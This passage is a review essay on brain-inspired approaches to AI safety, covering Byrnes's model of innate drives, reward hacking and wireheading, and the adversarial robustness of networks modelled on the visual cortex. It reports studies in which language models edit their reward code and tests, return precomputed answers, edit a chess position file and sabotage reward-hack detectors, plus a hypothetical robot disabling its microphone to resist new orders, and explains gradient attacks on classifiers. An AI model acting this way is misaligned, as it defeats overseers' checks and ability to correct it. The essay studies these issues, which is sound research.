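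Hawkins therefore doubts that such a machine could threaten humanity's existence. To do so, it would have to accept one request and then ignore every later one, and it would have to control enough of the world's resources to stop people from intervening. He thinks designers would have to deliberately make a machine that ignores later requests, and that no sensible society would let it control so much. He also expects engineers to add safeguards, as they do with automatic brakes in cars.

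### Old brain and new brain

Many neuroscientists reject the division of the brain into old and new parts. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) criticises the popular idea that evolution added new layers on top of an unchanged reptile brain. Reptiles and birds have a pallium, a region closely related to the neocortex. Supposedly old structures, such as the thalamus and cerebellum, also take part in human thought and grew along with the neocortex. An engineer who copied only the neocortex might leave out parts that intelligence needs.

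This objection weakens Hawkins's history of the brain more than his argument about safety. For safety, it matters whether the parts that learn about the world are separate from the parts that set goals, whatever their age. Byrnes divides the brain this way. His learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and contains almost no useful knowledge at birth. His steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely fix what it does. Lizards have both subsystems. The division isn't perfectly sharp, since steering circuits also change somewhat with experience, but it still holds if the pallium and neocortex are related.

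### Someone has to choose the goals

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that knowledge and goals are separate. But people want machines to do things, so some part of the machine has to judge which plans are good. Hawkins himself imagines robots that build a settlement on Mars, and he notes that nobody would want them to lie around in the sun instead.

Byrnes expects the judge to be a fairly simple program, because an intelligent judge would need goals of its own. Suppose the robots need an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant. A judge this simple has no concept of a lubricant. It can only learn, step by step, that thoughts about the oxygen machine tend to lead to a finished settlement, and that thoughts about the lubricant tend to lead to the oxygen machine.

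The process can go wrong in two ways. The program may reward something other than what its designers wanted, or the robot may learn values that differ from what the program rewards. Hawkins gives an example of the second problem in his own book, where he encourages people to use the neocortex to overrule the old brain.

The first problem is common even in games. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes retells a case in which a student evolved programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. The winning program requested moves so far away that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed. Nobody had thought to rule this out, and the crash counted as a win.

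A machine can also come to ignore later requests even if nobody designed it to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If its owner is about to ask for tea instead, the robot can predict that the new order would leave the coffee unfetched, so switching off its microphone would serve its current goal better. Hawkins could fairly answer that a sensible designer would include obedience in the goal, but the designer would then have to express obedience in code that a clever planner can't exploit.

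A designer could instead train a neural network to recognise good outcomes. Byrnes objects that a powerful planner would look for whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like the network's training examples. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates an image classifier, for example, they often get strange patterns or static. This is a reason to distrust the network's scores when a planner searches hard for high ones, though it does not establish how hard real systems would search.

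LLMs are a difficult case for Hawkins. In the first stage of training they learn to predict text and receive no reward, so he would expect them to end up with roughly a map of the world and no desires. But people with desires wrote the text, and Byrnes points out that such a model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. If developers connect the model to software that can carry out its plans, this kind of imitation becomes goal-directed behaviour. An AI can therefore acquire something like human motives without any counterpart to the old brain.

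### How an instinct could recognise a joke

Byrnes's account of the brain has to explain how simple innate circuits can respond to complicated learned ideas. For example, a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed. The steering subsystem helps produce the feeling, but genes can't have given it the concept of a colleague. That concept exists only in the learning subsystem, as a pattern of activity that differs from person to person. Adam Marblestone describes Byrnes's proposed solution in the magazine Asterisk.

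The steering subsystem does its own simple sensory processing. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished analysing a scene. Signals like these let the steering subsystem produce some reactions from birth.

Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors then learn to predict those reactions. Each assessor receives input from many cells in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do, such as cause goosebumps, tears or flight. Connections that improve the prediction stay strong, and the others fade. One assessor predicts how good or bad a thought will be overall. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors.

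Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it began as a way to signal to a play partner that an attack isn't serious. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit triggers laughter when an animal detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles a baby.

A standard learning rule shows how an assessor could extend this to new situations. Its prediction is

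p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the activity of an input cell and wᵢ is the strength of its connection. After each event, the connection changes by

Δwᵢ = η(t − p)xᵢ

where t is what the steering subsystem actually did and η is the learning rate. Suppose one cell responds to a father's wiggling fingers, its connection starts at 0, and η is 0.5. If the baby sees the fingers, gets tickled and laughs, t is 1 and the connection rises to 0.5. After a second time it is 0.75, and after a third 0.875. The fingers alone now predict laughter. A cell that responds to the father's jumper would lose any strength it gained in this way, because he also wears the jumper at dinner, when nobody laughs.

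The steering subsystem can use the prediction as an input, so the baby starts to laugh before the tickling begins. As the child's concepts grow more abstract, so do the cues that predict laughter. Eventually a slightly embarrassing remark among friends can combine mild danger and safety as tickling once did, and the innate circuit needs no built-in concept of a remark to respond to it.

The same arrangement would let the brain reward a thought as well as an action. Someone can feel guilty about a plan before carrying it out, even if nobody would ever find out. Byrnes considers this the main difference between the brain's rewards and the ones engineers usually write, which depend only on what the system does and what happens next.

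### Evidence for the two subsystems

Marblestone cites several findings that fit this account. One is a 2023 report by Fei Chen and colleagues that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types. We would expect this if genes specify the steering circuits in detail and leave most of the cortex to learn. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could require many cell types whether or not the regions teach the rest of the brain.

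Young songbirds provide evidence that brains can compute complicated rewards internally. A bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it, so the reward depends on comparing a sound with a memory rather than on an outside event. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals are suppressed, and it performs the song as it stands without learning from the comparison.

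Fruit flies show that one brain can have many training signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which carry information about different combinations of internal state and outside cues. Each kind signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. These compartments could work like simple assessors.

Some experiments have also found circuits for particular drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. David Anderson's laboratory found cells there that control when mice mate. Gloveli, Brecht and colleagues (2023) traced rats' responses to tickling and play to the periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain. When they blocked activity there, the rats played less and made fewer of the calls that scientists compare to laughter. Byrnes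 had expected the laughter circuit to be in the hypothalamus, but he also counts the midbrain as part of the steering subsystem.

All this supports the claim that innate circuits below the cortex influence what animals learn. The support for Thought Assessors is much weaker. Byrnes predicts that they are mostly in an extended part of the striatum, but nobody has identified a set of them in a mammal and followed one as it learned. A good test would be to silence a suspected assessor for fear. If the theory is right, the animal should still react to an innate threat, such as a looming shadow, but no longer to a sound it had learned to associate with a threat. That result would also fit some older theories of conditioning, so researchers would still have to show that the cells learn by predicting the steering subsystem's output. Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details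 and that its account of particular social instincts is incomplete.

### Byrnes's social drives

Byrnes uses the model to explain why people care about one another. He proposes that when someone thinks about another person's feelings, the thought briefly activates some of the same assessors as having those feelings. The steering subsystem can detect from cues such as faces and voices that the thought concerns another person, and it produces a reward or a punishment. His 2025 post *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* gives the example of two people paying attention to each other. If the other person seems pleased, you feel good, so you come to want them to like you and what you do.

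The effect depends on whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy, which gives four drives.

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they are happy | Approval Reward: it feels good when they are pleased with you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation Reward: it feels good to upset them |

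Other familiar motives would follow from these. On Byrnes's account, Approval Reward leads people to seek status, avoid blame and follow norms. He doubts that genes could make status itself a goal, because it is too abstract for an innate circuit to recognise. Approval Reward would also make people proud of their own conduct, even when nobody is watching, because they can imagine how an admired person would see them.

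### Using the drives in AI

In July 2026 Byrnes considered which of these drives to build into an AI. He assumes that somebody already knows how to build a system that learns like a human brain and wants his advice on what its reward should be. He would leave out the two drives directed at enemies.

Byrnes worries about Sympathy Reward by itself because an AI that wanted only to make people feel good might put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AI want to respect people's wishes and take pride in behaving well. Byrnes hopes that sympathy can be made strong enough to have an effect without overwhelming everything else, but he admits that this argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right strength.

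Byrnes also worries that the AI might care too little about people or too much about teddy bears, depending on what triggers its sympathy. It might also behave well only while it could imagine being caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out, but a far more capable AI might know that nobody ever would. On the other hand, he says he also dislikes telling lies that nobody would mind, and is quite willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them. This suggests that he values honesty as part of who he is. He thinks such pride in being honest could survive a large difference in power, although it wouldn't arise automatically.

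How an AI developed its pride would therefore matter. Someone can become a proud wine expert because admired friends love wine, or because wine tasted wonderful from the start. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI, because one that learned honesty by seeking approval might learn to seem honest instead, since that is what earns approval. He would rather build an AI that hates being confused, in the hope that it would come to take pride in finding the truth and explaining it. The AI's job would be to study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it found.

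This is Byrnes's favourite plan, but he expects it to fail. People might ignore the AI's advice, or the AI might escape their control. The plan also needs a way to recognise human emotions inside the AI's learned concepts, and no complete model of those emotions exists. In comments on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes says he isn't claiming that Approval Reward is definitely a great plan for aligning AI.

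These doubts count against the plan as a design but not as a research programme. Brain research suggests a kind of reward engineers might not have thought of, but it doesn't show that the reward would work in a machine with no childhood, no body and no equals who could punish it.

### If AI doesn't learn like a brain

All of this applies to AI only if future systems learn the way Byrnes says brains do, by reinforcement learning with a model of the world for planning and a fixed source of reward. He says his warnings about such systems don't mainly concern today's LLMs. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he argues that LLMs get most of their abilities from copying human text, even though developers now also reward them for answers that a computer can check.

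His argument uses a rough measure of how much each stage of training contributes, which is the number of times the stage doubles the chance of completing a task. Suppose an untrained network has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, imitation raises it to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Imitation then contributes log₂(10⁹⁷), or about 322 doublings, and reinforcement learning contributes log₂(900), or about 10. The numbers are invented, but he cites experiments in which models without reinforcement learning could often solve the same problems when given up to a thousand tries.

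A commenter objected that the doublings may differ in importance, since text prediction teaches a model facts such as which pastries a bakery sells, while reinforcement learning may change its goals and how it reasons. This objection is strong where safety is concerned. Byrnes's own example of a long task also shows that a small contribution can matter a lot. If a model needs 20 correct steps in a row and gets each one right 10% of the time, its chance of success is 10⁻²⁰. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, the chance is about 36%. Byrnes regards this as sharpening an ability the model already had, but it gives the user a system that can do a task it would otherwise almost never complete.

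Byrnes also claims that LLMs will never reach general intelligence. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira summarises his view as a prediction that LLMs will plateau before becoming truly dangerous. Byrnes says people can do a kind of "figuring things out" over long periods that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever".

Events in 2026 have made that harder to believe. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. It then assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. One is ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the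 leading models scored under 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

ARC-AGI-3 seems to test a form of figuring things out, though over a much shorter time than Byrnes has in mind. LLMs have also answered long-standing questions in mathematics, including the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Byrnes replies that mathematicians could understand that result quickly using ideas they already had. He contrasts it with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go after at most a few days of playing against itself. He thinks LLMs absorb what people have built and adjust it a little.

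That is a difference in how the systems learn, but it is a very demanding standard. Most human experts also spend their careers making small additions to others' work, and people count them as generally intelligent. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to predict from his claim what LLMs will be unable to do. He is confident that they couldn't wipe out humanity and then colonise the galaxy by themselves, but less sure that they couldn't wipe out humanity.

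In *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026), Byrnes restated the view that the brain's learning algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs". He said he had copied the passage from the previous year with minor updates, so the year's results evidently hadn't changed his mind. Even if LLMs turn out to have no important limit, he could be right that a more powerful algorithm exists, and his work would then still apply to a later kind of AI. But the stronger LLMs become without such an algorithm, the less we can learn from his model of the brain about the systems likely to matter first.

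### Rats that rewarded themselves

A second argument from the brain's drives starts with a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. They placed electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever that delivered a brief current. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed about 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters switched off the current, the rats soon stopped. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats a short period each day to press for either food or stimulation. Some with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation and starved.

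People who worry about AI call the equivalent behaviour wireheading. They predict that a capable system trained with rewards will take control of the reward signal instead of doing its job. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne set out the reasoning in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going and a camera that reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. From its experience so far, the AI can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has a reason to keep the paper there and stop anyone from removing it.

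Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes a step in this argument in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In many learning algorithms, reward only determines how training changes the system. A simple version of the update is

Δθ = η × R × ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here θ is the system's weights, η is the step size, R is the reward, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, but nothing in the formula makes the system want R.

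The formula also applies only to actions the system has tried. If a cleaning robot has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering with its reward on each attempt, it has about a 1% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 attempts. In the other 99% of cases, training strengthens only cleaning. By the time the robot can understand its reward signal, it may care about clean floors and not about the signal.

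The rats' behavior fits Turner's view at least as well as it fits the prediction about AI. They pressed the lever after they had felt the current, and nothing suggests that a rat without an electrode wants one. People can understand such rewards without having tried them, and many avoid heroin because they expect to enjoy it too much.

Turner's argument is weaker for systems that plan. In the online exchange *I was under the impression that PPO was a recently invented algorithm*, a critic mocked the argument by pointing to AlphaZero, which searches ahead for winning moves. The reply was that reward isn't the target even in AlphaZero, in the sense the speaker intended. The disagreement is partly about terms, but planning makes a practical difference because an agent that explicitly predicts its future rewards can discover tampering by thinking about it.

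In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, Byrnes accepts that such systems don't perfectly pursue their reward. He doesn't find this reassuring, because an agent can want something other than its reward and still not care about people. If a supervisor rewards an AI by smiling, Byrnes expects the AI to learn to want smiles more readily than to want to be kind, since smiles are simpler to represent and come closer to the reward. An agent could also tamper with its reward to keep its current goals. If part of the reward has never been triggered, it hasn't influenced what the agent wants, and the agent might delete it before it does.

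### Reward hacking in language models

Experiments on LLMs provide more direct evidence than experiments on rats can. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, starting with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could see and edit the code that calculated its reward. It changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests that could have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never did this in 100,000 trials. Reward tampering can therefore emerge without anyone training for it, but it was rare even under conditions designed to encourage it.

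Less extreme cheating is much more common. The evaluation organisation METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When asked to write a faster program, for example, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it as its own. It cheated in under 1% of more than 1,000 attempts at other software tasks. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, and it answered no every time.

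Other results need more careful labels. Palisade Research (2025) asked models to beat a strong chess program, and some edited the file that recorded the position. A commenter in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* notes that Palisade's researchers call this specification gaming, meaning the model exploits the wording of a task. They reserve "reward hacking" for what a model does to earn reward in training, and the chess experiment involved no training.

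The best test of Turner's view so far comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. When they repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

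The reward was the same in both versions, and both models learned to exploit it, but they turned out very differently. This supports Turner's claim that a reward alone doesn't determine what a system comes to want. It gives less support to his suggestion that systems may never discover how to exploit their reward, because these models had been given descriptions of the tricks, as future models probably will be.

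Azarbal and colleagues (2026), who include Turner, developed a related method called recontextualization. They ask a model to answer under instructions that discourage cheating, then train it as if the instructions had allowed cheating. The models became less likely to flatter users, lie to them or write code that passed faulty tests, even though the researchers hadn't corrected the rewards. Byrnes acknowledges in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that changing the instructions during training can limit the damage. He still expects LLMs to become more ruthless as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because he thinks it weakens the decency they picked up from human text.

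## Are networks modelled on the visual system harder to fool?

Few experiments have tested whether copying empathy or innate drives makes AI safer, but since 2017 researchers have repeatedly measured whether networks that resemble the visual system are harder to fool. An attacker could exploit a network that is easy to fool, for example by making a car misread a road sign.

### How tiny changes fool a network

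An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to see. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) repeat a plausible explanation from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, which is that a network adds up so many inputs that a tiny change to each can produce a large change in the total.

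Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a cat scores 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1, to −0.5, so the classifier answers "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01.

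Real networks are more complicated, but a similar method works on them. The attacker calculates the gradient, which is how the network's error would respond to a change in each pixel, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. This is the fast gradient sign method, and stronger attacks repeat it many times with smaller changes. Researchers usually state the largest allowed change to a pixel as a fraction of the 255 steps of brightness in a digital image, so 4/255 means four steps. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked images during training and teach the network to label them correctly.

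People hardly notice these changes, so many researchers expect a network that processes images as the brain does to resist them too. This assumes that human vision would withstand attacks as well designed as the ones that defeat networks, and that its resistance comes from the part of the brain that engineers copy.

### The saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli took the idea for their defence from dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Parts of these branches behave like switches, so only about 10 to 100 inputs can add up in the simple way that makes the classifier above fragile. They applied this idea without simulating dendrites, by adding a penalty during training that pushed units towards saturation, where a unit is already fully on or fully off and so hardly responds to changes in its input.

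The saturated network appeared highly robust. On handwritten digits, the fast gradient sign method cut a standard convolutional network's accuracy from 99% to 6%. The saturated version, trained without adversarial examples, still got 98% right, compared with 84% for an adversarially trained network.

Within weeks, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) showed that the attack had probably failed for a numerical reason. Brendel and Bethge trained their own saturated network, and it too seemed robust, with 96.6% accuracy under attack. But for 97.9% of the images, the gradient was exactly zero, so the attack had not changed the image.

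Rounding can produce such zeros. One type of unit they tested outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is its total input. The slope of that curve is the output multiplied by 1 minus the output. If z is 20, the output is 0.999999998, which a computer that keeps about seven digits stores as 1. The computed slope is then 1 × 0 = 0, so the attack has no direction to follow. Halving z barely changes the output, to 0.99995, but the slope becomes about 0.00005, which the computer can store.

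Brendel and Bethge scaled the inputs down in much this way while calculating the gradient, then gave the altered images to the original network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. They didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they couldn't rule out some difference between the two groups' networks, but after this result the original claim needed new evidence.

An attack searches for a change to the input that makes the network err. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the same attack would have succeeded on a fragile network. Some defences make the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the weakness, which is called gradient masking. An attacker who knows how such a defence works can often get around it, so a fair test needs attacks designed for that defence.

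*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes another defence that failed this way. The defence kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range. A change that large can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so the attack must have missed changes that would fool the network. The designers had presented these accuracy figures as crucial evidence that the defence was genuinely robust.

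### A simulated visual cortex

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues made a more careful attempt in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They compared 30 image networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. Networks that predicted the recordings better were also more accurate under weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

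The researchers then replaced the first layers of standard networks with a fixed model of V1 and trained the remaining layers as usual. They called the result a VOneNet. The filters in the V1 model respond to stripes of various widths and orientations, in proportions that match measurements from monkeys. Half of the units behave like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells and half like their complex cells. The model also adds random noise to each unit, because a real neuron responds somewhat differently each time it receives the same input.

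| Version of the ResNet50 network | Ordinary photographs | Weak attacks | Common corruptions, such as blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With simulated V1 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| With adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The simulated V1 raised accuracy under attack by about 35 points, almost as much as adversarial training did. It lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 4 points, compared with 13 for adversarial training, and needed no extra training. However, the attacks that limited the change to each pixel allowed at most 1/255, while adversarial training used changes of up to 4/255. The results therefore don't show that the two defences are equally good against the larger changes that adversarial training is meant for.

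Dapello and colleagues also removed parts of the V1 model one at a time. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, which is most of the gain. Removing the complex cells lowered it by 4.5 points, and removing the simple cells lowered it by 2.0. Replacing the monkey-like mix of filters with an even mix made no clear difference to accuracy under attack.

Noise explained only part of the improvement. When the researchers added the same noise to a standard network without the V1 filters, they got less than half of the total improvement, averaged over attacks and corruptions. The noise and the filters apparently do more together than separately. The noise mattered most during training, since a network trained with it kept over half of its gain when the researchers switched it off for the attack.

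The results for noise complicate the argument from the brain. Engineers were already using random noise as a defence. The V1 model also predicted the monkey recordings about equally well with and without noise, although its robustness changed greatly, so this measure of similarity to the brain did not capture the component that mattered most for robustness. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on biology. Noise spreads out the network's internal responses, so its responses to an image and to a slightly altered copy overlap. Too much spreading also makes categories harder to tell apart, which would explain why accuracy on clean inputs falls.

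Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to test seven VOneNets with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but it failed to run on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier results may have overestimated the networks' robustness. A failed run is weaker evidence of this than a successful attack would be. Dapello's team had anticipated the gradient problem by averaging the gradient over ten samples of the noise at every step, and their attacks reduced accuracy to zero once they allowed large enough changes to the images. The benefit is probably real, but its size will remain uncertain until someone attacks these networks with a wider range of methods.

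Hoak and colleagues tested 118 other networks. A network's average similarity to recordings from the visual system explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Some individual measures predicted robustness much better, including similarity to V1 responses to textures, which Dapello's team had also used, and the tendency to recognise objects by shape instead of texture. Robustness may therefore depend more on a few particular features of biological vision than on a general resemblance to the brain.

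Later versions simulate more of the visual system. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds the processing that happens before the cortex and reports a relative gain of 12.3% on corrupted images. Including a V1 model as well increases the gain to 18.5%, which would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 47%.

### Training on brain recordings

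Engineers can also train a network to match recordings, without deciding in advance which features of the brain matter. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording from thousands of neurons in V1. They then trained a network to classify small pictures with a loss that was essentially

loss = classification loss + α × Σ (Sᵢⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

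Here Sᵢⱼ is how similarly the network responds to photographs i and j, Mᵢⱼ is how similarly the mouse neurons respond to them, and α is the weight given to matching the two. If photographs of a fern and a fishing net evoke similar activity in the mouse neurons, the network learns to represent them similarly too.

The method helped a lot with random noise. At the highest noise level, the network got about 50% of pictures right, compared with about 20% for a standard network. The method helped much less against attacks designed to fool the network.

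| Training | Typical smallest change that fooled the network (brightness from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0025 |
| With shuffled mouse data | 0.0030 |
| With mouse data | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

The shuffled data still produced more than half of the small gain, even though it no longer matched the right photographs. An adversarially trained network withstood changes more than eight times as large as the mouse-trained network could. Li and colleagues fairly point out that adversarial training is designed for this kind of change and does worse on others.

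Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, then asked whether the method needed mouse data. The mouse-based similarities correlated strongly (0.83) with how similar the photographs were pixel by pixel. So they replaced Mᵢⱼ with a target near 1 for pairs of photographs whose pixels were very similar, near −1 for pairs that were close to opposite, and 0 otherwise. The resulting networks were about as robust as the mouse-trained ones against random noise and two kinds of attack, and both methods failed against a third kind. Attias and colleagues present this as a way to use insights from the brain without recordings. It also means that the original benefits are poor evidence that mouse vision contains a special protection.

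Recordings from primates may contain more useful information. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a network to classify images and, at the same time, to predict the activity of 458 neurons in macaque V1. It did better than a standard network on 9 of 14 common types of image corruption, although not on weather effects such as fog. Training on shuffled recordings gave no benefit.

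Training networks to match higher visual areas seems to make them harder to fool than training them to match V1. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to match seven areas of the human visual cortex. The higher the area, the better the network resisted attacks, and the trained networks consistently resisted them better than controls that used shuffled data or random signals. A simple pixel rule is less likely to explain this pattern, since higher areas respond to more complex features than V1 does.

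Shao and colleagues also tested one possible reason for the improvement. People recognise objects mainly from detail of medium fineness, and networks that relied more on such detail were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But when the researchers trained networks directly to rely on it, robustness didn't improve and sometimes got worse, so the correlation alone would have been a poor basis for a defence. Training networks to rely on coarse detail helped only modestly.

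In 2023 Joel Dapello and others trained networks to match recordings from the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway for recognising objects. They reported better resistance to attacks and more human-like behaviour. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) report in *BIRD* that the gains shrink when the images come from categories or settings outside the recorded set. That is a serious limitation for safety, since attackers can choose such images.

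### Is biological vision robust?

The best evidence against the premise that brains resist these attacks also comes from the IT cortex. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed image changes to alter the activity at 21 recording sites in macaque IT. They built a network model of the sites, attacked the model, and showed the altered images to the monkey. They then used the monkey's responses to improve the model, and repeated the process over six days.

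For the same size of change, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The measurements understate how sensitive the neurons are, because the researchers could attack them only through an imperfect model. A fairly small change to an image of a dog could make a site that normally responded weakly to dogs respond as strongly as it did to the kind of image it normally responded to most. People detected even smaller changes only 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

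Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that sensitive neurons don't make perception fragile. If the brain identifies a dog from the combined activity of many neurons, changing the activity of one need not affect the answer. They assume that the altered images didn't fool the monkey, which seems likely. But an attacker could in principle target all of these neurons at once, and Guo's experiment didn't test such an attack. Guo and colleagues leave open whether later processing corrects the errors or primates' object recognition is less robust than people think.

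Experiments on people don't settle the question either. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that images designed to fool networks could also mislead people who saw them only briefly. But they changed pixels by up to 32/255 of their range, far more than a typical attack on a network. Guo and colleagues note that with changes that large, an attacker could paste in another object. Nobody seems to have misled people with changes as small as those that fool standard networks. Human vision has also never been tested with the kind of tailored attack that defeated the saturated networks, because nobody can calculate a gradient through a person's brain.

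### Robust networks in 2026

A network can be made fairly robust without making it more like the visual system. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studied four of the best robust image classifiers, all conventional designs with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255, the classifiers still got between 42% and 62% of images right.

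To compare these networks with people, the researchers generated 1,008 images that pairs of the networks confidently labelled differently. One network might label an image a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On images designed to make a network disagree with one of the others, each network matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

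The four networks' agreement with people had to average 50%, because whenever two networks disagreed and a person picked one of their answers, one network was right and the other wrong. That average is therefore weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. Two other results are more informative. No network did clearly better than the rest, and 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images agreed with people only 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time on the same images.

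Brain recordings support the same conclusion, though the findings are not entirely consistent. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to macaque IT and a neighbouring visual area than ordinary networks were. Dapello's team had found that such networks predicted V1 unusually well, so whether they resemble the brain more closely may depend on the brain area and the measure used.

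Pogoncheff and Beyeler's method, BIRD, also trains a network to match another system's internal responses, but uses a second artificial network instead of a brain. A small "teacher" network first learns to classify images despite 15 kinds of corruption. A "student" network then trains only on clean images, with a loss that rewards it for classifying them correctly and for responding similarly to images that produce similar responses in the teacher. When the teacher had learned 10 image categories and the student 100, the student's accuracy on a mixture of clean images and new corruptions rose by about 4.5 points. This closed about a third of the gap to a student trained on corrupted images, compared with about a sixth for the best competing method.

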